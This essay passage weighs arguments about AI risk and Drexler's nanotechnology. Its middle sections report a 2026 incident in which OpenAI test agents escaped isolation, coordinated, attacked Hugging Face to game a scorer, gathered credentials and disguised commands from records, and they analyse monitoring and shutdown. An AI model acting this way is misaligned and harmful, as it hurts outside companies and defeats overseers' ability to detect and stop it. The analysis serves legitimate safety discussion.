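In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad addresses a stronger argument. He raises five challenges to the leading theorems meant to show that artificial agents are likely to seek power. If he is right, advocates lose their mathematical support for claiming that power-seeking is likely, but Russell's coffee machine example would still show that harmful behaviour is possible without a drive to dominate.

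### A break-in over a test score

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was a copy of an AI model working on a task on an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, outside investigators from the AI-risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

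Many of these agents had been unintentionally given impossible tasks. They soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

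The agents broke into another company to get a passing mark. This is the kind of harm without malice that Russell had described, and LeCun and Zador's article gives no reason to expect it. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

The incident gives less support to Russell's claims about self-preservation. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs early, at the risk of failing, so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. Russell's coffee machine would never do this, because another machine delivering coffee does nothing to fulfil its objective. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation began as a side effect of training its agents to work in teams.

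LeCun's point about brakes holds up better than his point about motive, though not perfectly. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for solving tasks by forbidden methods, which may have strengthened their habit of using them. A leading company had therefore trained a powerful system on a flawed objective without noticing. But OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. When it later tried ChatGPT's usual instructions and software setup, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

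Reducing each agent's chance of finding a way into a system is valuable, but less so when agents share their discoveries. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 per cent chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 0.01 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11 per cent. In the real attack, hundreds of agents were using one agent's method within hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

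The damage was serious but limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had a narrow brief. They looked mostly at a single week and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. They also relied heavily on AI tools that they say are often unreliable.

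Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, is much more worried than their joint report suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she gives her personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure measures distance, though readers could easily mistake it for a probability. On the path she describes, agents would have to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems that might detect it and recruit newer models. The company, and eventually governments, would also have to come to depend on the agents.

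The July agents showed that a large group can coordinate and can try to hide its cheating from a scorer, but not that such a group would seek control over people or could survive a company's efforts to remove it. Cotra reasonably fears that later agents will be harder to catch, but that is a forecast, and the break-in is evidence only for its early steps.

### Turning it off

In the 2019 exchange, LeCun said that once the robot has brought your coffee, you can turn it off. A commenter under Cotra's essay had a similar suggestion for OpenAI, to unplug the internet. These answers are sufficient if the danger is one visibly misbehaving machine in a known building. LeCun was right that even a superintelligent machine would need hardware, which people can attack.

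A more careful version of the risk argument begins before anyone reaches for the switch. Somebody has to notice the problem, understand how serious it is and decide to act while the system is still running only on machines they control. The accounts by OpenAI and Axios, together with a timeline from the programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, show how long this took in 2026:

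| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed such cases in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage | Security staff rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face | It did not notice |
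| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It contacted Hugging Face, unaware that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert arrived | It began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes | It realised that its agents had carried out the attack |

OpenAI began stopping the runs 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and 22 days after the alert in June. It does not report that any agent prevented this, so the off switch seems to have worked, but for most of the summer nobody who could use it understood why they should. The attack on Hugging Face had already wound down on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine.

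The switch-off rebuttal assumes that people will know in time when to act. If they will, the rebuttal is strong against any scenario in which one company controls all the machines involved. OpenAI has some evidence for that assumption. It says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This approach is close to LeCun's 2019 suggestion that some AI systems could police others. However, OpenAI estimated the warning time by looking back at an attack it already understood, and the next attack may look different.

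The premise is less certain if the agents are trying to hide. In July the agents researched ways of altering their own records to fool the scorer. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found an agent appearing to run one command while running another. These were small tests and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent successfully rewrite the original record of its actions. But if a company monitors its agents through records they can alter, it might not learn that it needs to turn anything off.

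Another commenter asked why OpenAI had not run the test on a machine that was not connected to anything else. This is a fair criticism of a test, since OpenAI had given the agents access to a shared service for installing software and they found a way out through it. Isolation is much less practical for a finished product, because customers want agents that can send messages and work on live systems.

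Being able to turn a system off also does not help if people depend on it too heavily to do so. Russell made a related point about Facebook in 2019. Its computers can physically be powered down, but he argued that "we cannot switch it off" because the platform belongs to a corporation whose own objective is profit.

### A guarantee relative to a model

Some researchers would like a guarantee of safety before anyone switches a powerful system on. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who include Russell and Bengio, set out a way to get one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

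- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a number, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of breaking the specification.

The simplified proposal is that mathematicians will prove that an AI cannot cause harm in the real world. Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs are out of reach because a proof concerns symbols, while the most important threats involve physical and biological systems that nobody can model and measure precisely enough.

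Dickson is right about symbols, but Dalrymple and colleagues had already allowed for this by making their guarantee relative to a model. The objection refutes only people who forget that qualification, although calling the approach "guaranteed" makes it easy to forget. His objection about modelling does carry over to the actual proposal, because every version of it needs an adequate world model. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the model is adequate, and let δ be the chance that the model is inadequate. Then:

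Chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million but δ is one in a hundred, the overall limit is about 1 per cent, and a stronger proof would barely improve it. Researchers have to estimate δ from experience and experiments because they cannot get it from the same proof.

Advocates can reply that a model may be adequate without being precise. Imagine a warehouse robot that travels at up to 2 metres per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and can slow down by at least 1 metre per second every second on any floor in the building. Its stopping distance is at most:

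2 × 0.1 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 2.2 m

If the robot's designers prove that it always starts braking at least 2.2 metres from a stationary obstacle, they have shown that it will not hit one. They need only a safe lower limit on braking force, not a theory of how rubber grips concrete. The guarantee fails if spilled oil halves the braking force, because the robot then needs 4.2 metres to stop.

Dickson's objection is strongest where nobody knows a safe limit of this kind. An AI that designs drugs could affect human bodies in ways its makers did not foresee, and one that advises voters could affect what millions of people believe. Designers could keep the AI safe by restricting it to jobs with well-understood limits, such as warehouse work, but it would then not be a general-purpose assistant. Other companies might build one anyway.

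The 2026 break-in shows both the weakness and the appeal of the proposal. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the agents' isolated environment, but they escaped through previously unknown flaws in the software service inside it. A proof of isolation that assumed the service was secure would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape. But software follows exact rules, so a verifier could in principle check the service's code in a way that nobody can check a human body.

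The 2024 paper was a research agenda and did not present a general-purpose AI with such a guarantee. In August 2026 OpenAI had an urgent reason to want that guarantee. It announced tighter isolation, more monitoring, security testing and changes to training as remedies, but did not mention formal proofs.

### Slow change and small change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society gradually, and they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Many replies treat them as if they thought AI unimportant, which is an easy misreading given the title.

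Narayanan and Kapoor's argument divides technological change into four stages. Narayanan illustrates them in a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals begin using the product to make simple apps, and eventually people adapt more deeply, for instance by having software made for each person. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster research need not speed up the later stages. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

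Several critics have mainly attacked the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the AI Narayanan expects, which could automate much of people's work, would be highly abnormal. Both may be right, but a strange technology can still spread slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She then asks a different question, whether AI might transform what it means to be human.

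Narayanan and Kapoor are partly to blame for these replies. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, predicted that the label would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor now say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as exceptional.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, does address slow diffusion. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users determine the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Many people started using AI without waiting for their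 institutions to approve it.

The reply, however, begins with a small straw man. It says Narayanan and Kapoor think safety worries may keep people from using AI for decades, but the passage it quotes predicts this only for "high-consequence tasks", such as assessing the risk that a criminal will reoffend. Without that qualification, every programmer who uses a chatbot looks like a counterexample. Doctors who use ChatGPT are better evidence, because medicine is high-consequence. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, and so is far from handing the task over to AI.

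The two sides also disagree about how to measure adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study's estimate of the gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of hours gives 25 per cent at both ends of the range, which implies that AI makes each hour of use about a quarter more productive. At that rate, the total gain stays small until people use AI for much more of their working day.

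AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. This is sound, but one important decision does not show that whole industries will change quickly. AI Futures Project also expects the hours to rise quickly, and the 2024 figures are too old to confirm or refute this.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about self-driving cars comes closer to the main disagreement. They observe that developing these cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. AI Futures responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently would not need decades. This is a good answer about how fast a machine could learn, but people also need evidence that the machine is safe.

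Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet is equally dangerous, the chance that it completes *n* hundred million miles without a fatal crash is e^(−*n*), which is about 5 per cent when *n* is 3. The fleet would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Faster learning would not reduce that distance. But 10,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover it in 300 days, so this requirement need not cause decades of delay once a company has permission to run a large fleet.

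AI Futures' stronger reply is that the companies that develop AI are the ones that need to adopt it first. It expects them to use their newest models immediately, with little regulation in the way. If those models greatly speed up AI research, they might produce a superintelligence that could overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Slow adoption by hospitals would then matter much less.

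In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also say that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, mostly talks past them in his response. That complaint is too harsh about diffusion, since Alexander quotes their argument at length and challenges its central premise. But neither side has shown whether a much more capable AI could get past regulators, slow institutions and the need for real-world tests. Very fast progress inside a laboratory would not settle that question.

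The Hugging Face attack poses a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many opportunities to intervene. Yet the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. They could reasonably count a test on connected computers as a kind of deployment, but in that case some dangers can arise before the slow process of adoption has begun.

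They also say that controlling AI without aligning its goals does not seem particularly hard. OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the agents supports this view as far as the technology is concerned, but the company had not been running those monitors on the test.

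## Weighing a rebuttal that misses and a proposal that changes

Smalley's point about fingers did not refute mechanosynthesis, and LeCun and Zador's point about testosterone did not refute the argument that power helps with almost any goal. The reader still has to decide whether a failed rebuttal makes the proposal more believable and, when advocates reply "that is not what we proposed", whether they are correcting the critic or changing the proposal.

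### What a failed rebuttal is worth

Donald Hobson thought bhauth had dismissed nanobots for weak reasons. He wrote that people should treat an unusually bad argument against a position as evidence for that position, because if nanotechnology were impossible, better arguments against it would probably exist.

He was appealing to conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability. If finding a good rebuttal would make someone less confident, then looking for one and not finding it must make them more confident. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

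Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives some machine a 30 per cent chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, she has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no good rebuttal. (The other 10 per cent allows for persuasive mistakes, such as Bickerton's.) If it is infeasible, she has a 60 per cent chance of seeing none. When no good rebuttal turns up, her new probability is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39 per cent

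If she finds a good rebuttal, her probability drops to 0.03 / 0.31, or about 10 per cent. Before she looks, she has a 69 per cent chance of ending at 39 per cent and a 31 per cent chance of ending at 10 per cent, which average to the 30 per cent she started with.

So Hobson is right in principle, but the calculation assumes that critics made a serious attempt. Suppose they barely looked. Then she would probably see no good rebuttal even if the machine were infeasible, say 85 per cent of the time instead of 60:

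0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 31 per cent

Her belief has hardly moved. Critics who do less work also publish fewer persuasive mistakes, so the 90 per cent should rise as well. Raising it to 96 per cent puts her belief at about 33 per cent, which is still a small change.

The absence of a good rebuttal can even lower the reader's probability that a machine is feasible. Good scientists seldom spend a month refuting a scheme they consider hopeless, so hopeless schemes may attract worse critics than promising ones. If the reader would see no good rebuttal 95 per cent of the time when the machine is infeasible, and only 90 per cent of the time when it is feasible, then seeing none lowers her probability to 29 per cent.

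This also reconciles Hobson's rule with Yudkowsky's remark about flying saucers. People make silly arguments for and against nearly everything, so a single silly argument against nanobots is almost no evidence either way. It becomes evidence only if it is the best argument that able critics could find after trying.

Smalley was certainly able, but in the letters that Baum introduced, the book he discusses by name is *Engines of Creation*, which he had read in 1991. He asked Drexler to explain how selective chemistry could work on dry surfaces, although *Nanosystems* has a chapter on mechanosynthesis. He may have read that chapter and found it unconvincing, but he doesn't discuss it. The failure of his fingers argument is therefore closer to the 85 per cent case than to the 60 per cent case.

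Richard Jones's critique is a better test. He had read *Nanosystems* and had strong reason to say so if Drexler's machines broke a physical law, but he reported no obvious violation on his blog, Soft Machines. This is decent evidence that the machines are feasible in the weakest sense, but not in the stronger senses, where he found serious gaps.

A reader can also mistakenly count the same failed search several times. In the first calculation, each failed search multiplies the odds of feasibility by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Five independent failed searches would raise her estimate from 30 per cent to about 76 per cent. If five critics all repeat one magazine article, they count as one search, and her estimate should rise only to about 39 per cent.

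Hobson's reasoning has another weakness, which would remain even if critics were more diligent. He assumes that if something is impossible, people can find a good argument showing why. Such an argument exists for perpetual motion, but a molecular factory might fail because a thousand necessary reactions each go wrong slightly too often, for different reasons. Nobody could fit all those reasons into an article, and critics could search honestly for years without finding a general objection.

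### Correction or retreat

An advocate who says "that is not my proposal" may be telling the truth. Dated texts make it possible to check, by asking three things:

- Did the answer appear in print before the criticism?
- Does the revised proposal make new claims that somebody could test?
- Does it still support the conclusions that people drew from the original?

If the proposal already answered the objection when the critic raised it, the critic missed the answer. An advocate who added the answer afterwards has not necessarily done anything wrong, since people ought to change their minds when critics find mistakes. But then the critic deserves the credit, and the advocate should say that the proposal has changed.

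Suppose the engineer with the battery airliner adds the emergency generator only after a critic points out the missing reserve. Her published proposal did not include the generator, but others can easily test the change by weighing the generator and recalculating the range. The revised aircraft may well fly, but it would no longer rely on batteries alone.

In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of when a revision is respectable. He observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory the first time it fails. They protect a "hard core" of central claims by adjusting the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if these adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, at least some of which are confirmed, and degenerating if they only explain failures that have already happened.

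When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unknown planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the calculations, later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Lakatos imagined a physicist who keeps defending such a prediction, first by claiming that a cloud of dust hides the missing planet and then, when a satellite finds no dust, that a magnetic field has disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each excuse can be tested when the physicist makes it, but no test confirms it.

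For a proposed machine, the equivalent of a new prediction is a more specific claim about what will work, such as a named reaction with an error rate. Lakatos conceded that a degenerating programme can recover, and neural network research did so in the 1980s. His test therefore measures a programme's progress so far and cannot establish that its goal is infeasible.

The third question exposes a different trick, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the "motte and bailey" in 2005, after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is the pleasant but poorly defended land where people want to live, and the motte is a mound with a cramped tower where they retreat under attack. Some arguers similarly defend a modest claim while critics are pressing them, then return to a bold one once the critics have left. This is objectionable because they return to the bold claim. Someone who moves to the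 modest claim, says so and stays there has corrected herself.

Critics can also shift between a modest claim and a stronger one. In his last letter, Smalley made a modest point about the short list of reliable reactions. A few paragraphs later, he again said that he had given reasons why such an assembler "cannot be built", but a short list does not show that.

### Drexler's proposal from 1981 onwards

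In 2003 Drexler told Smalley that his proposal "is, and always has been" to position reactive molecules mechanically, not to manipulate individual atoms. Readers can check this claim against Drexler's earlier texts.

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, described how molecular machines could be built in stages. Engineers would first learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, then use them as parts for machines that hold molecules in position while they react. Those machines would build a second generation out of compact, strongly bonded structures. Drexler conceded that protein machines need water and moderate temperatures. He proposed the second generation partly to escape those limits, since its machines could work at low pressure with highly reactive ingredients.

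An outline of the answer to Smalley's dilemma about water was therefore in print 22 years before he posed it. Drexler had not worked out the dry chemistry in 1981, so Smalley could still reasonably ask for it. Drexler's claim about the fingers is correct. Nothing in the 1981 paper requires a separate finger for each atom. Its "mechanical arms wielding molecular tools" might make a reader think of hands, but the tools strain existing bonds while the machine forces a new molecular group into place.

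The paper also made a testable prediction. Chemists could not yet predict how natural proteins fold, and some took this to mean that nobody could design new ones. Drexler replied that design is easier, because a designer can ignore proteins that fold unpredictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably, a designer who needs only a few has 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

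In a note added in 1988, he reported that chemists had designed a small protein from scratch while the problem of predicting natural folds remained unsolved. The protein was also far more stable than typical natural proteins of similar size, at 22 kilocalories per mole compared with 4 to 9. Lakatos would have counted this as progress. The result confirmed the first and least controversial stage of the route.

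Drexler's popular 1986 book, *Engines Of Creation*, kept the mechanism but claimed much more for it. Assemblers still use reactive molecules as tools, and protein machines still build tougher successors. But Drexler titles one section "Universal Assemblers" and promises that they will make almost anything the laws of nature allow. In 1981 he had written that one might "speculate" that his machines could make most structures of technological interest, but by 1986 he wrote that assemblers "definitely are feasible".

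Drexler based that "definitely" on two facts, that molecular machines already perform basic functions and that engineers can combine parts with such functions into complex machines. These are good reasons to think that some kind of assembler is possible, but they don't show that it could build nearly everything. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out, he also wrote on page 246 that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". A critic who attacks the idea of a machine that makes literally anything has therefore missed a published qualification, though it appears far from the heading.

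The 1986 book also introduced the self-copying machines that alarmed people. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the 1986 book's list of what a replicator needs besides an assembler, including a molecular tape of instructions and a reader to translate those instructions into arm movements.

Six years later Drexler described the factory in *Nanosystems*. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory takes in small organic molecules and passes them through ten stages, in which increasingly large machines join increasingly large parts. The book was published nine years before Smalley's article, so Drexler did not invent the nanofactories in his 2003 letter to avoid Smalley's criticism.

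Drexler had not dropped the small assembler in 1992, however. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that *Nanosystems* also proposes a minimal, self-contained assembler, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms in a package roughly 100 nanometres across. Someone who learned about the subject from the 2003 letters would not guess this. In them, Drexler correctly said that nanofactories contain no roaming, replicating nanobots, but he did not say that he had once made replicating assemblers famous or that he had since changed his emphasis.

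Drexler and Chris Phoenix were more open about it in their 2004 paper *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Drexler accepted that runaway replicators were possible in theory, but said that nobody could build them with the tools of the time and that current plans did not include them.

The original prospect of very rapid growth survives without free-roaming replicators, as the word "exponential" in the title suggests. If a one-kilogram factory could build a copy of itself every hour, and each copy did the same, there would be about 17 million of them after a day, provided somebody kept them supplied with materials and energy. The danger of an accident is much lower, because a factory fixed to a bench and dependent on special supplies is unlikely to escape and consume the countryside, although somebody could still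 build a free-roaming replicator on purpose.

Drexler looked back over these texts in a conversation recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). He said that *Engines* had tried to estimate the outer boundary of what might be possible, with a less conservative standard of proof, while *Nanosystems* argued for a smaller range of materials and products. He complained that people sometimes take a criticism of one book as a criticism of the other. The range of products did vary a good deal over the years:

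| Year | What Drexler said the machines could build |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Perhaps most structures of technological interest |
| 1986 | Virtually any stable pattern of atoms |
| 1992 | A narrower range, with diamond-like materials as the main example |
| 2003 | "Chemically diverse structures", including metals and semiconductors |
| 2015 | Products that match or exceed the performance of everything modern industry makes |

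The 2015 version improves on the 1986 one because it describes what the products do without promising any particular arrangement of atoms. A factory with a few dozen reliable reactions might satisfy it. But it is still ambitious, and goes well beyond what anyone could infer from the fact that positioning molecules makes them react.

A charge of motte-and-bailey against Drexler has some force here. Much of his first letter to Smalley defends the modest claim about positioning, but his second ends with warnings about unilateral disarmament, and those warnings depend on factories being cheap, fast and versatile. He separately argued that the factories would be fast, because a moving part made a million times smaller has a million times less distance to cover and can work a million times as often. That suggests a working factory would be productive, but not that it could make a wide range of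 things.

One of Drexler's later corrections was unfair to his critics. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, he described an early machine that would unblock chosen sites on a surface and let molecules drift in from the surrounding liquid. He said that it would not "pick up and place" molecules, and called that idea a common misinterpretation of his work. But in 1986 he had described a programmable protein machine that would hold a large molecule while bringing a small one up against it in the right place. Although he had since thought of an easier first step, critics who pictured a machine picking molecules up and placing them had read him correctly.

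Drexler's defence against the fingers passes the test of dates easily, but his defence against the nanobots passes only in part. By Lakatos's standard, the programme produced new theoretical claims up to 1992, and others, notably Freitas and Merkle, later added specific reactions that experimenters could try. The Ottawa company's carbon experiments count in favour of mechanosynthesis but don't confirm Drexler's route, because the company skipped the protein machines and went straight to hard surfaces.

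### Who has to show what

Drexler thought in 1981 that he had already done enough to put the burden on his opponents. In a part of the paper headed "Firmness of the argument", Drexler wrote that anyone who denies the feasibility of advanced molecular machinery must apparently maintain one of three things:

- Designing proteins will remain infeasible indefinitely.
- Complex machines cannot be made of proteins.
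- Protein machines cannot build second-generation machines.

He added that arguing for any of these would seem to require a general principle that rules out success, and he could not think of one.

He was right that anyone who calls the technology impossible needs an argument covering every design. Even a good proof that one of his stages can't work might leave another route open. He suggested, for example, that if proteins proved too hard to design, engineers could develop another chain-like molecule that folded more predictably.

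But a sceptic can say that Drexler has not shown feasibility without denying it. For that she needs only a gap in his argument, not a general principle. His route works only if all three stages succeed. If a reader gives each stage an independent 80 per cent chance, the whole route has about a 51 per cent chance, so she can doubt it without believing that any particular stage will fail.

Advocates don't always have to supply a detailed design. Drexler gave a good example, a clock made of zirconium. We can know that it is feasible without drawing one, because people have made clocks from other metals and zirconium is a metal with known properties. The proteins in his first machines similarly resemble proteins that cells already use. His argument needed more support for the second-generation machines, which would work dry and build a great variety of solids, because they resembled nothing that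 existed. The further a proposal moves from working examples, the more of the design its advocates have to supply.

Proponents should also provide more support for a proposal when they ask for more. Someone proposing a laboratory experiment can reasonably offer a sketch, but someone who wants a national programme, or who uses the proposed machine as a premise in an argument about the fate of humanity, should be able to say which steps are essential and what supports each one. Critics likewise need a much stronger argument to claim that no one should ever work on a proposal than to say that they would not fund it yet.

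Sometimes neither side proves its case, as in 2003, when Drexler had no complete design and Smalley had no general argument. Each man treated the other's failure as evidence for his own view, but an outsider should accept neither inference without knowing how hard the other man had tried. Calling such a proposal "unproven" is accurate and doesn't imply a 50 per cent chance that it is feasible.

She can also let time do some of the work. Drexler wrote in 1986 that these developments would sweep the world in ten to fifty years, which means between 1996 and 2036. Suppose a reader had given that forecast an even chance of being right and had thought every year in the period equally likely. By 2026 three-quarters of the period had passed without any assemblers. Her probability that they will arrive by 2036 should then be:

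(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20 per cent

This is a judgement about the date. It says much less about whether anyone could ever build them.

An outsider who has to make a decision often doesn't need to settle the argument first. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being feasible, would cost 100 million pounds to develop and would be worth 500 million if it worked. Funding it outright would lose money on average, because the expected return is only 50 million. But suppose a 5-million-pound study could reliably determine whether the machine would work. The funder would go ahead only if the answer were yes, so the study is worth paying for even though the machine will probably fail. The expected gain is 0.1 × (500 − 100) − 5, or 35 million pounds.

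A real study would be less reliable than that, and the 2006 review of molecular manufacturing could not give a firm answer. The United States had nearly ordered a more direct study. According to The New Atlantis, a change of wording replaced a planned study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible with one on molecular self-assembly, which chemists had already achieved. Some of Drexler's supporters blamed the change on the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented mainstream nanotechnology companies. Its president responded with an article that mocked them as "pseudo-pundits", among other things.
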